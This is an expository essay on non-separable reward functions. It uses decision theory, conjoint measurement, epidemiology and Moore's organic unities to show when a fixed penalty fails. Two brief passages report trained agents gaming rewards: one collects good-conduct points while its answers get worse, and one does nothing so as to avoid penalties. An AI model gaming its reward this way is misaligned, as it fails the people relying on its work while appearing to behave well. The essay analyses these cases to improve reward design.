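# Non-separable reward functions: when a penalty's effect depends on the rest of the action

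## Separable and non-separable rewards

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and a reward function assigns a number to what the agent did or brought about. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training adjusts the policy to make the average return, the total reward over a whole course of action, as high as possible. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

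Designers usually build a reward from several terms. A penalty is a term they subtract, usually with a fixed weight, to discourage some element of the behaviour. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that earns 10 in every state where no mail is waiting and the robot is carrying none. In a short run where mail arrives and the robot delivers it, the rewards total 20, and a penalty of 1 for each action other than staying put reduces this to 16. In language model training, the unwanted element may be a destructive command, and *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific bad actions of this kind, which a machine can check.

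Subtracting a fixed penalty for an element is correct only if the element does the same harm regardless of what else is present. An element is any part or feature of an action or outcome that can be present, absent or vary in amount. A reward function is separable, or additive, when no element's contribution depends on the others, so the value of the whole is a sum with one term per element. For example, if an apple is worth 5 to someone, a hat is worth 7, and the two together are worth 12, the values are separable. Many rewards and preferences are non-separable, and in some of them removing an element that is bad on its own makes the whole worse.

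Reinforcement learning doesn't require a reward to be a sum of one term per element. It does use a sum over time, since Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds, rather than confirming or refuting it. Even where those conditions are met, the reward at a single moment can be any function of the state and the action. People who write rewards as weighted sums add the assumption that this function splits into one term per element.

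### A climb with and without danger

Take a mountaineer who likes climbing, dislikes danger as such, and likes a dangerous climb best of all. Two elements, each present or absent, give four cases:

| | No danger | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| **No climb** | 0 | −4 |
| **Climb** | 3 | 8 |

The marginal effect of an element is the change in the value of the whole when someone adds that element and holds everything else fixed. Without a climb, danger takes the value from 0 to −4, so its marginal effect is −4. Within the climb it takes the value from 3 to 8, a marginal effect of +5. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 5 − (−4) = 9. Written out from the four cells, it is

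8 − 3 − (−4) + 0 = 9.

Starting from the climb gives the same 9. Climbing adds 3 when there is no danger and 12 when there is, and 12 − 3 = 9. The interaction is therefore a property of the pair. It also equals the error from valuing each element alone and adding the results. The climb's 3 and the danger's −4 add up to −1, but the dangerous climb is worth 8, which is 9 more.

An agent trained on that sum would choose the safe climb and forgo 5 units of value. No single weight on danger can fix the sum, because the correct weight is −4 in one row and +5 in the other. The best compromise, +0.5, is wrong by 4.5 in both.

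Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for risks. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) give lung cancer risks of 0.0011 for people who neither smoke nor have been exposed to asbestos, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. The interaction is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = 0.0299. Asbestos adds about 0.006 to a non-smoker's risk and about 0.036 to a smoker's.

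### Constant effects, changing sizes and changing signs

Asbestos is harmful in both groups, though, and danger in the climb is not. That difference matters more for a penalty than the bare fact of an interaction. Keep three cells of the climb table as they are and vary only the value of the dangerous climb:

| Value of the dangerous climb | Effect of danger within the climb | Interaction | Grade |
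|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 0 | Constant effect |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | Effect changes in size |
| −10 | −13 | −9 | Effect changes in size |
| 8 | +5 | 9 | Effect changes sign |

If the effect is constant, a fixed penalty of 4 is right everywhere. If only the size of the effect changes, the penalty still has the right sign but is too large or too small in some contexts, so an agent may occasionally make a bad trade-off. A sign reversal is worse because the penalty then discourages something that improves the action as a whole.

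An interaction reverses the effect of an element that is bad alone only if the interaction is positive and larger than the harm the element does alone, which is 4 for danger in this example. The −9 and the 9 in the table are equally large, but only the 9 makes danger good.

The middle grade also depends on the scale of measurement. VanderWeele and Knol give a hypothetical example in which a drug raises the chance of a cure from 0.02 to 0.05 in one genetic group and from 0.04 to 0.10 in another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, so the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, but the increase is 0.03 in the first group and 0.06 in the second. A hospital with 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group or six in the second, so it should go by the difference. Similarly, if an agent's return is a sum of rewards, taking logarithms of those rewards could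 change which policy is best. A sign reversal doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because any rescaling that keeps better outcomes above worse ones still puts the dangerous climb above the safe one, and danger without a climb below having neither.

Geneticists classify interactions between mutations in much the same way. *Ensemble epistasis*, a study of why the effects of mutations don't add up, distinguishes magnitude epistasis, where a second mutation changes only the size of the first one's effect, from sign epistasis, where a mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another. In reciprocal sign epistasis, the effects of both mutations reverse. The climb example is like sign epistasis but not reciprocal sign epistasis, because the effect of danger reverses while climbing is good with or without danger (3 or 12). *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications*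 describes sign epistasis as common and as the form of epistasis that makes prediction hardest.

### Dependence in the world and dependence in the valuation

A bad element can be necessary for a good one even when the reward is separable. An omelette needs broken eggs, so forbidding broken eggs also rules out the omelette. Suppose broken eggs are worth −2, an omelette is worth 5, and the two together are worth 3. The interaction is 3 − 5 − (−2) + 0 = 0, so the total value is a plain sum. The omelette depends on the eggs because of how cooking works, not because of how the reward combines their values.

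Removing the broken eggs while keeping the omelette, as when a neighbour brings one round, raises the value from 3 to 5. Removing the danger while keeping the climb lowers the value from 8 to 3. A fixed penalty of 2 on broken eggs therefore does no harm, provided the omelette is rewarded with 5, because an agent that knows how omelettes are made will break eggs to make one and leave them alone otherwise. No fixed penalty on danger works this way for the climb.

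It can be hard to tell whether a real case is separable. If the mountaineer prefers the dangerous route only because it leads to a finer summit, the dependence comes from the mountain rather than the reward function, and the table should have listed the summit as an element. Testing this would require offering the same summit by a safe route and seeing whether the mountaineer still prefers the dangerous one.

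An action's effect on value can change sign because of how the world works, even when the value function is simple. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks imagine a robot that lifts one side of a table with a glass of water on it. The water spills if only one side rises, but not if both rise together. If a spill is worth −1, lifting the left side changes the value by −1 when the right side stays down and by +1 when the right side is rising, an interaction of 2. The same is true of lifting the right side. The value function contains only the fixed value of a spill, because their framework puts the physics of the glass in the transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to the next. A penalty on spilling would therefore work, but a penalty on lifting a side would fail just as it does for the climb.

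### Choosing the elements

Whether a reward is separable therefore depends on how one divides up what the agent does. The glass reward is non-separable over liftings but separable over spills. One can try to make the climb separable in the same way, by calling danger "thrill" when it comes with a climb and "mere danger" when it does not, and assigning them 5 and −4. The reward for the dangerous climb is then the sum 3 + 5 = 8. But the interaction is now in the description, because one has to look at the climb to know which word applies.

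Schwarz (2022), in *Is value additive?*, defends this move as the right way to think about value. He likes cycling and he likes music, but not both at once, which he explains by saying that he also cares about being able to focus. Kant supposedly held that happiness is good in virtuous people and bad in vicious ones, and Schwarz thinks the missing component here is people getting what they deserve. He argues that if swapping one component for another sometimes makes things better and sometimes worse, we haven't yet found all the components that matter. His claim covers only what a person values for its own sake, so dependence between means and ends, as with the eggs, doesn't count against it. He also grants that, as a last resort, one can treat the complete outcome as the single thing that has value.

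Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that any set of values is additive under some division into parts. His parts are statements, and the smallest ones are denials, such as "this is not a dangerous climb". Each of the four cases in the climb table implies the denial of the other three, so its value has to be the sum of those three denials' values. This works if each denial is worth a third of the table's total, 7/3, minus the value of the case it denies. The denial of the dangerous climb gets 7/3 − 8 = −17/3. The other denials get −2/3 (safe climb), 19/3 (danger alone) and 7/3 (neither), which add up to 8, the value of the dangerous climb. The same method works for any four numbers, so we learn nothing about the mountaineer from it.

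Brown concludes that additivity is a substantial claim only where the parts are complete, meaning that each can exist on its own, as a singer can perform the vocal line of a song without the band. "Not a dangerous climb" is incomplete, because nobody can bring it about without bringing about something more specific. Danger and climbing can each occur without the other, so whether their values add is a substantial question.

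Decision theory has a parallel dispute about when preferences are consistent. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are no longer circular if staying home after an offer of mountaineering, which looks cowardly, counts as a different outcome from staying home after an offer of Rome. Broome worries that if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, the requirement of consistency rules out nothing. He proposes counting two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier's test is instead whether Maurice cares about the difference. Mamou argues that Dreier's test is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that decision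 theory needs a separate account of which descriptions capture what matters to the agent.

For a reward function, the standard can be more practical. A redescription solves the problem if someone can detect the new element without first judging the whole, and if the element's value holds in cases that weren't used to set it. Suppose a calm kayak trip is worth 2 to the mountaineer. If white water raises that to 7, the value of 5 for thrill holds outside climbing. If white water lowers it to −2, "thrill" was only another name for the dangerous climb. *RLVP* includes a sound redescription among its examples of bad actions, where the new element is a call that the agent issues before the call's precondition holds. The call alone may be good or bad, but a machine can check the precondition.

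Boutilier, Dean and Hanks make the corresponding point about time, calling separability "a property of a particular representation". A reward that depends only on whether mail is there now cannot express the rule that mail must not sit for more than ten minutes. Adding the waiting time to the state makes this possible, but it also increases the number of states and makes actions clumsier to describe.

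Changing the wording of the specification only hides the problem if the designer still measures the same thing. If the sensor still detects danger and the penalty still depends on its reading, the agent will stay on the safe route.

### Where the dependence can lie

An element's effect can depend on the other chance outcomes of a gamble, as when a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble to receiving its average for certain. It can also depend on other time steps, as with the waiting mail, or on other components of the same action, as when two items on one page repeat each other. It can depend on what another agent does, as when one robot lifting the table alone would spill the water but two together would not. The value of avoiding a penalty may also depend on whether the agent does its task at all. *RLVP* reports that training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome drove task success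 to zero in every repetition, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. A weighted sum that includes success can still go wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language-model agents, describes a reward that added points for correctness to points for good conduct, such as grounding answers in evidence and avoiding redundant steps. This reward shaped behaviour better than correctness alone, but the conduct points were often easier to earn, and a model could collect them while its answers got worse.

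## When a value can be written as a sum of its parts

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists and psychologists worked out the conditions under which a value can be written as a sum with one term per element. These conditions concern which outcomes a person prefers, so a designer can check them before choosing any numbers.

### Preferential independence

An element is preferentially independent of the others if a person ranks its levels in the same order whatever fixed levels the other elements have. *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) illustrates this with used cars. Price usually qualifies, since few buyers would rather pay more for the same car. Size may not, because a buyer may prefer the larger of two cars if both have power steering but the smaller if neither does. Large cars are hard to handle without power steering. This kind of sign reversal cannot occur if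 every element is preferentially independent.

A sum requires more than this, because groups of elements must also be independent of the rest. Winterfeldt and Fischer ranked places to live by type of home, length of the drive to work, and whether there was a high-speed transit system nearby:

| Rank | With fast transit | Without fast transit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farm, 20 minutes | Farm, 20 minutes |
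| 2 | Farm, 1 hour | Apartment, 20 minutes |
| 3 | Apartment, 20 minutes | Farm, 1 hour |
| 4 | Apartment, 1 hour | Apartment, 1 hour |

The farm is always preferred to the apartment, and the short drive to the long one, other things equal, so neither preference reverses. But the second- and third-ranked options swap places between the columns. A sum can't produce this swap, because fast transit would add the same amount to both options. A penalty on driving time would have the right sign in both columns, but no single size would work, because the extra 40 minutes must subtract less than the farm adds in one column and more than it adds in the other.

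A sum can, however, handle an element that is good in small amounts and bad in large ones. Suppose someone's ideal tea has two spoons of sugar and one slice of lemon, and its value falls by the square of each departure from that ideal. A third spoon lowers the value by 1 however much lemon is in the cup, so a penalty on sugar beyond two spoons works. If instead the best number of spoons is always one more than the number of slices, the third spoon is too much with one slice and just right with two. *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories* (Fishburn, 1977) gives the general version. Value is a sum if the curves joining equally good options are circles around the ideal point, but independence generally fails if they are ellipses tilted against the axes.

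### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 that independence of groups is enough for a sum under certain conditions. As Fishburn sets them out, they are:

- Every combination of levels is a possible outcome.
- Each element varies without gaps, as money or time does. (Formally, its levels form a connected and separable topological space.)
- The person can rank all outcomes consistently, and the ranking is continuous, so it doesn't jump when levels change very slightly.
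- At least three elements affect the ranking.
- Every group of elements is preferentially independent of the rest.

There is then a function for each element such that one outcome ranks above another exactly when the sum of its function values is higher. The only changes to the functions that preserve this are multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant to each.

With only two elements, the last condition covers just the single elements, which is too weak. Suppose a walker rates nine walks by length and view:

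| | Dull view | Fair view | Fine view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Medium** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Long** | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Longer is always better and so is a finer view. Yet no sum gives this ranking. The short walk with a fair view (3) beats the medium walk with a dull one (2), so in any sum

short + fair > medium + dull.

The medium walk with a fine view (8) beats the long one with a fair view (7), so

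medium + fine > long + fair.

Adding these and cancelling "medium" and "fair" from both sides leaves short + fine > long + dull. But the walker rates the short walk with a fine view at 4 and the long walk with a dull view at 6.

Debreu's theorem for two elements therefore adds a condition called double cancellation, which forbids this pattern. The pair (x, a) denotes an outcome with level x of one element and level a of the other. If (x, a) is at least as good as (y, b), and (y, c) is at least as good as (z, a), then (x, c) must be at least as good as (z, b). The version with "equally good" in place of "at least as good" is the Thomsen condition. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013, a reprint of the 1960 paper) takes the underlying mathematics from G. Thomsen's work on three families of parallel lines in a plane. If value is a sum, stretching the two axes can turn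 the curves joining equally good outcomes into parallel straight lines. These lines are one family, and the lines of constant x and constant a are the other two.

Debreu's theorem requires elements that vary without gaps, so it doesn't apply directly to the many elements of an agent's behaviour that are either present or absent. Later work shows how far this requirement can be relaxed. An element is solvable, roughly, if one can always adjust it to make up exactly for a change elsewhere. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* gives examples showing that independence guarantees that the value can be written as a sum only if at least three elements are solvable, or two if the Thomsen condition also holds.

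If all the elements have finitely many levels, double cancellation isn't enough either, and larger tables need longer cancellation conditions. In practice, one doesn't have to check these conditions one by one. Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, points out that data fit a model of this kind exactly when a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. For a sum, these are linear, and a computer can solve them directly.

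### Interactions that disappear on another scale

These theorems are about rankings, which stay the same under any increasing transformation of the values. Some interactions can therefore be removed by changing the scale, without changing the ranking. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 with neither of two elements, 2 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 6 with both. The interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. The natural logarithms of the four values are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, and their interaction is 1.79 − 1.10 − 0.69 + 0 = 0, because 6 is 2 × 3 and logarithms turn products into sums.

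When an action has two elements that are each present or absent, some rescaling of the value removes the interaction as long as the sign of each element's effect doesn't depend on the other. One of the four outcomes is then the best and another the worst, so a sum only has to put the remaining two in the right order.

With more elements or more levels, some interactions in size remain after any rescaling, as in the walker's table. Tversky compares two theories of how well an animal performs a task. In Clark Hull's theory, performance is learning × drive × incentive, so taking logarithms gives a sum. In Kenneth Spence's, it is learning × (drive + incentive). If any one factor stays fixed, the two theories give the same predictions, so an experimenter has to vary all three to tell them apart. For example, suppose one animal has learning 1 and drive 5, and another has learning 2 and drive 2.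 With an incentive of 0, Spence's formula gives 5 and 4, so the first animal performs better. With an incentive of 10, it gives 15 and 24, so the second does. The trade-off reverses, as it did between the farm and the apartment, and no rescaling can undo that.

A sign reversal is easier to detect and, like the climb, remains after any increasing transformation. No such rescaling can therefore turn the value into a sum, because the element's single term would have to be both negative and positive.

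Sums are still popular among people who know that the conditions for using them can fail. Winterfeldt and Fischer defend sums as robust because they can approximate other models rather well when each element's value rises or falls steadily with its level. This is a good reason to tolerate many interactions that change only the size of an element's effect, but it doesn't justify using a sum when the other elements determine whether that effect is positive or negative.

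### Why gambles fix the scale

Rescaling the rewards of an agent that maximises expected value can change its choices, even if the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Suppose the outcomes are again worth 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the agent can choose between 3 for certain and a coin flip between 6 and 1. The coin flip has an expected value of 3.5, so the agent takes it. If each value is replaced by its natural logarithm, the coin flip has an expected value of 0.90 and the certain outcome is worth 1.10, so the agent declines the coin flip.

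Only affine rescalings, which multiply by a positive number and add a constant, leave all choices between gambles unchanged. For example, a value of 3 is exactly as good as a 40% chance of 6 and a 60% chance of 1, because 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. To keep them equally good, a rescaling φ must satisfy φ(3) = 0.4φ(6) + 0.6φ(1), which puts φ(3) on the straight line between φ(1) and φ(6). The same is true of every other value in between. An affine rescaling multiplies the interaction by a positive number, and the added constant cancels out, so it can turn the interaction of 2 into 20 but can't turn it into 0.

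Interactions in size therefore matter to such an agent even if its ranking of outcomes without risk is additive. Winterfeldt and Fischer describe a test for them that compares two gambles. In the first, a coin flip gives either a 1973 Porsche with $4,000 or a 1961 Volkswagen with a smaller sum. The second swaps the money, so the Volkswagen comes with the $4,000. Both gambles offer the same chance of each car and of each sum of money, so a person who values an outcome as the sum of its parts must be indifferent between them. Winterfeldt and Fischer expect most people to prefer the second gamble because it avoids the worst outcome, the Volkswagen with the smaller sum.

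The difference in expected value between two such gambles is half the interaction. With the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, the interaction is 2. A coin flip between both elements and neither averages 3.5, and a coin flip between one element and the other averages 2.5, so the difference is 1. For someone who prefers the second car gamble, the interaction between cars and money is therefore negative. Fishburn proved that an expected-utility maximiser's values can be written as a sum if and only if the maximiser is indifferent in every test of this kind.

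### Utility independence and the multiplicative form

Keeney's (1971) *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* defined a weaker condition that still makes values manageable. A group of elements is utility independent of the rest if a person's preferences among gambles on that group stay the same at any fixed levels of the other elements. This is stronger than preferential independence, which covers only outcomes without risk. In another of Winterfeldt and Fischer's examples, a person who is sure of getting a colour television prefers an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 to a sure $15. Without the television, the same person takes the $15, because the loss would hurt more. The person prefers more money to less in both cases, so preferential independence holds, but utility independence fails.

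When one element y is utility independent of another element x, the value has the form

u(x, y) = f(x)g(y) + a(x), with f(x) always positive,

as *Finite-Degree Utility Independence* (1982) states it. Changing x can stretch or shrink the effect of y and shift the whole scale, but it can't turn the effect of y upside down.

If every group of elements is utility independent of the rest, the value is either a sum or a product. Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, write the product as

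1 + kU = (1 + k k₁u₁)(1 + k k₂u₂) ⋯ (1 + k kₙuₙ).

U is the value of the whole outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and each uᵢ is the value of element i alone, on the same kind of scale. The weight kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the value of an outcome with element i at its best and everything else at its worst. The constant k is greater than −1, and one finds it by setting every uᵢ to 1. If the weights add to 1, k is 0 and the form becomes a plain sum.

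Suppose a delivery robot gets 0.5 for delivering a parcel but dirtying the floor, 0.2 for keeping the floor clean without delivering, 1 for doing both, and 0 for doing neither. In the multiplicative form, 1 + k = (1 + 0.5k)(1 + 0.2k), so k = 3. A dirty floor lowers the reward by 0.2 if the robot fails to deliver and by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it delivers. The second loss is 2.5 times the first, and 2.5 is the parcel's factor in the product, 1 + 3 × 0.5.

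A negative k makes the elements substitutes. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, k is about −0.83. The element weighted 0.6 then adds 0.6 on its own but only 0.2 when the other is present.

In the multiplicative form, the sign of an element's effect never changes. Raising uᵢ by a small amount raises U by that amount multiplied by kᵢ and by every other element's factor. When k is positive, every factor is at least 1. When k is between −1 and 0, every factor is still positive, because kᵢ and uᵢ are at most 1, so their product with k is greater than −1. A penalty that is right in one context may therefore need to be larger or smaller in another, but it never needs to become a bonus.

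This guarantee depends on every uᵢ staying between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot can also hand the parcel to a thief, and the designer extends the scale to give that outcome u₁ = −1. The parcel's factor becomes 1 + 3 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so a clean floor now lowers the value. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) proves a general result of this kind. If utility has no upper or lower bound, the product either reverses some preferences or reduces to a sum, because 1 + k kᵢuᵢ passes through zero as uᵢ runs over all numbers, unless k is 0. A designer who multiplies reward terms that can go negative may accidentally create such a reversal.

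### Conditions that allow reversal

Fishburn and Keeney relax utility independence to allow reversals. Under generalised utility independence, changing the levels of the other elements may leave a person's preferences among gambles unchanged, reverse them completely, or make the person indifferent among the gambles, so f in the formula f(x)g(y) + a(x) can now be positive, negative or zero.

In an example about chilli in food, g is 0 for no chilli, 1 for mild and 3 for hot. For custard, f is −2 and a is 4. For curry, f is 2 and a is 3.

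| | No chilli | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Custard** | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| **Curry** | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The ranking of chilli levels reverses between the two dishes, and so do preferences among gambles. In custard, mild chilli (2) is better than a coin flip between none and hot (average 1), but in curry the same coin flip (average 6) is better than mild chilli (5).

Generalised utility independence is still a demanding condition. Many people like a mild curry and dislike a very hot one. If the curry row were 3, 5 and 1, its ranking would be neither the same as the custard's nor the reverse of it, and the condition would fail. With only two levels of chilli, the condition always holds, because two levels can only keep their order, swap or tie. The climb in the previous section satisfies it for that reason alone.

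*Decomposition of multiattribute expected-utility functions* (1988) shows that if several groups of elements meet the condition and overlap, the value must combine the parts by adding or multiplying them.

A similar condition, sign dependence, applies to rankings of outcomes that are certain. Fishburn traces it to work by Ralph Roskies and to *Foundations of Measurement*, the 1971 treatise by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. For every group of elements, fixing the rest at different levels must produce either the same ranking or its exact reverse, except at levels where the person is indifferent to the whole group. Every value that is a product of one number per element meets this condition, even if some of the numbers are negative, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that a value can be written as such a product.

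Profit on shares, for example, is the number of shares times the change in price, times 1 for an investor who owns the shares or −1 for one who has sold them short (a bet that the price will fall). If the price rises by 3, owning 20 shares earns 60 and owning 10 earns 30, so more is better. If the price falls by 2, owning 20 loses 40 and owning 10 loses 20, so fewer is better. If the price doesn't change, the number of shares makes no difference. Selling short reverses the whole ranking of combinations of share number and price change.

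Logarithms can't turn this product into a sum, because they are defined only for positive numbers. Tversky notes the same restriction for Hull's formula. The ranking in the climb example can also be written as a product of this kind. If climbing is 1 and staying down is −1, and danger is 2 and safety is 1, the products are −2 for danger without a climb, −1 for neither, 1 for a safe climb and 2 for a dangerous climb. These values are in the right order, but an agent choosing between gambles would also need the differences between them to be right.

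Some models let the weights change sign instead. Fishburn describes one by Sayeki in which each element has a fixed value function, but its weight depends on the person's current goals and can become negative. For a penalty, this means choosing the weight after looking at the goal.

### Sums over small groups

All the forms above apply one rule to every element. Often only a few elements interact, and one can then keep the sum and let its terms cover small groups. With three elements, for example, the value might be

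u(x, y, z) = f(x, y) + g(y, z),

where y appears in both terms. Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove called the corresponding condition generalised additive independence. It holds if a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group. For groups of one element, this is the condition that the Porsche and Volkswagen gambles test.

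Suppose a meal is a dish with or without mild chilli, served with or without a glass of milk. The chilli table gives the value of each combination of dish and chilli. Milk adds 1 to a meal without chilli and 3 to a meal with it, whatever the dish. Without milk, chilli changes the value by −2 in custard and by +2 in curry. With milk, the changes are 0 and +4. The sum reproduces the sign reversal because one of its terms depends on both the dish and the chilli.

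We can test the grouping by comparing two coin flips in which every meal includes chilli. One gives either curry with milk, worth 8, or custard without milk, worth 2. The other gives either curry without milk or custard with milk, each worth 5. Both flips average 5, and the averages should match because the dish and the milk interact only through the chilli.

Grouping can greatly reduce how many numbers a designer has to specify. For ten elements that are each present or absent, the counts are:

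| Form of the value | Numbers needed | Can an element change sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 11 | No |
| Product with positive factors | 12 | No |
| Sum over a chain of neighbouring pairs | 20 | Yes, within a pair |
| Sum over all pairs | 56 | Yes |
| Full table | 1,024 | Yes |

For ten elements, the plain sum needs a starting value and one effect per element, and the product also needs k. A chain, which pairs each element with the next, adds nine interactions to the sum, and including every pair adds 45. If each element has five levels, a full table needs 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, numbers, while the chain needs nine tables of 25 numbers each, or 225 in total.

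Christophe Gonzales and Patrice Perny arranged such groups in networks, which they used to organise the questions that elicit the numbers from a person. The saving depends on the groups staying small. If milk soothed a hot curry but curdled in the custard, the dish, the chilli and the milk would need a single table of eight numbers, and each element added to a group doubles the size of its table.

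## Wholes that a bad part makes better

A formula with a joint term for two elements can represent a whole that a bad part makes better. Since G. E. Moore published *Principia Ethica* in 1903, philosophers have argued about whether such wholes actually exist. They mostly discuss intrinsic value, the value something has for its own sake rather than for what it leads to.

### Moore's organic unities

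In the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore warns against assuming that a whole's value equals the sum of its parts' values. He calls a whole organic if the two differ. His main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. Moore thinks this awareness has great value, even though the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness of other things is sometimes worth very little.

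He was more cautious about bad parts. He thought it certain that two bad things can form a whole much worse than their sum, but only possible that adding a bad thing to a good whole makes it better. In the last chapter, *The Ideal*, he gave compassion and courage as examples of the second case. He argued that both are admirable in themselves, and that both involve awareness of something evil or ugly and hatred of it. The emotion alone can't account for their value, because nobody would admire pity for a person who is happily enjoying something worth enjoying.

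Compassion is a useful case because it hurts. Suppose Mary may be in pain, and Jane may be in pain too. If both are, Jane's pain is compassion for Mary. If only Jane is, her pain has no object. With invented numbers, the four cases might be worth:

| | Jane feels no pain | Jane is in pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Mary is well** | 0 | −3 |
| **Mary is in pain** | −10 | −8 |

Jane's pain lowers the value by 3 when Mary is well and raises it by 2 when Mary is suffering. The interaction is −8 − (−10) − (−3) + 0 = 5. Moore calls this 5 the value "as a whole", which is what the combination contributes beyond its parts. Adding it to the values of the parts gives the value "on the whole", which is −10 − 3 + 5 = −8.

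Both numbers in the bottom row are negative because Moore holds that when the evil is real, the total is never good, however admirable the response. Mary's pain makes things worse whatever Jane feels, by 10 if Jane feels nothing and by 5 if Jane is in pain anyway. So nobody should hurt Mary to give Jane an occasion for compassion. But once Mary is suffering, Jane's response improves the situation, apart from any help it leads her to give. Moore treats punishment similarly. Wickedness and pain are both evils, but the two combined in punishment may be less bad than wickedness alone.

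A bad part can therefore make a whole better without making it good. Moore thinks a whole that includes an evil can be good only if the evil is imaginary, though he also allows ugly parts. The audience's response to Lear's sufferings or Iago's vice can be valuable even if neither exists. If they were real, he thinks, their harm would outweigh the good of the response. Ugliness is an easier case, and a short survey, *Organic Unities*, finds aesthetic examples especially convincing. An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful.

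### Outweighed and defeated

A good whole can also contain a bad part without being an organic unity. If an evening consists of a dinner worth 8 and a dull speech worth −5, it is worth 3, and it would be worth 8 without the speech. In "The Defeat of Good and Evil", a lecture from the late 1960s, Roderick Chisholm described a bad part like the speech as "balanced off", whereas one like the ugly patch is "defeated". Defeat depends on how the whole combines its parts, so simply adding a separate good part can balance off an evil but can't defeat it, as Adams explains in *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*.

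Chisholm gave a definition. A whole defeats some of the badness of a bad part if two conditions hold:

- The part is worse than the whole.
- The whole has no good part better than itself, except perhaps one that lies inside the bad part.

The evening fails the second condition because the dinner, worth 8, is better than the evening as it turned out. Suppose a painting is worth 8, its ugly patch is worth −1 on its own, and the rest is worth 6. No part is worth more than the whole, so the painting defeats the patch's ugliness.

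If the whole is good, removing a defeated part either makes it worse or leaves its value unchanged. What remains is also a part of the original whole, so if it is good, the second condition implies that it is no better than the whole. If it isn't good, it is worse than the whole.

This doesn't follow if the whole is bad. Suppose a part is worth −3 alone, the rest is worth 0, and together they are worth −1. Both conditions hold because the whole has no good part, but removing the bad part raises the value from −1 to 0. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, calls this kind of partial defeat "mitigation". He would call it "nullification" if the whole were worth 0, and "inversion" if the whole's value had the opposite sign to the part's. He applies these terms to good parts, but they carry over to bad ones. When the rest is worth 0, as here, only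 inversion is a sign reversal.

Chisholm and others used defeat to discuss why a good God would allow evil. The evils might be defeated in the world as a whole, like the patch in the painting. Adams thinks that isn't enough for what she calls horrendous evils, which give everyone reason to doubt that the life of a person involved in them could be a great good to that person. One of her examples is a truck driver who accidentally runs over his beloved child. It would hardly console him to learn that the accident was a side effect of creating a world with the best available balance of moral good over evil. Adams argues that God would have to defeat such an evil within the person's own life, and that closeness to God could do this.

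Moore accepts the appeal to organic unities as valid in principle but sees no reason to think it succeeds for any actual evil. Adams's point that defeat is relative to a whole can stand without the theology. A dark panel can improve a mural and still be ugly on its own. A claim that removing something bad would make things worse therefore needs to specify which whole would get worse.

### The additive fallacy

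Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to test the view that killing a patient is worse than letting the patient die. As Brown recounts it, Rachels imagined two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither seems morally worse, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either.

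Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to this style of argument, which he calls a contrast argument. Step by step, it runs:

1. The two drownings differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die.
2. The two men act equally badly.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die has no effect in the drownings.
4. So it has no effect in euthanasia.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth follows from the third only if a factor has the same effect in every case. That would be true if the moral status of an act were a sum of separate contributions from each factor, but Rachels's two cases don't support that view. People on the other side of the debate face the same problem, because a pair of cases in which killing does seem worse doesn't show that killing is worse in every pair.

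A contrast of this kind fills in only one row of a two-by-two table, and an interaction depends on both rows. Jane's pain lowers the value by 3 in the top row of the compassion table, but in Mary's case it raises the value from −10 to −8. Someone who looked only at the top row would expect −13.

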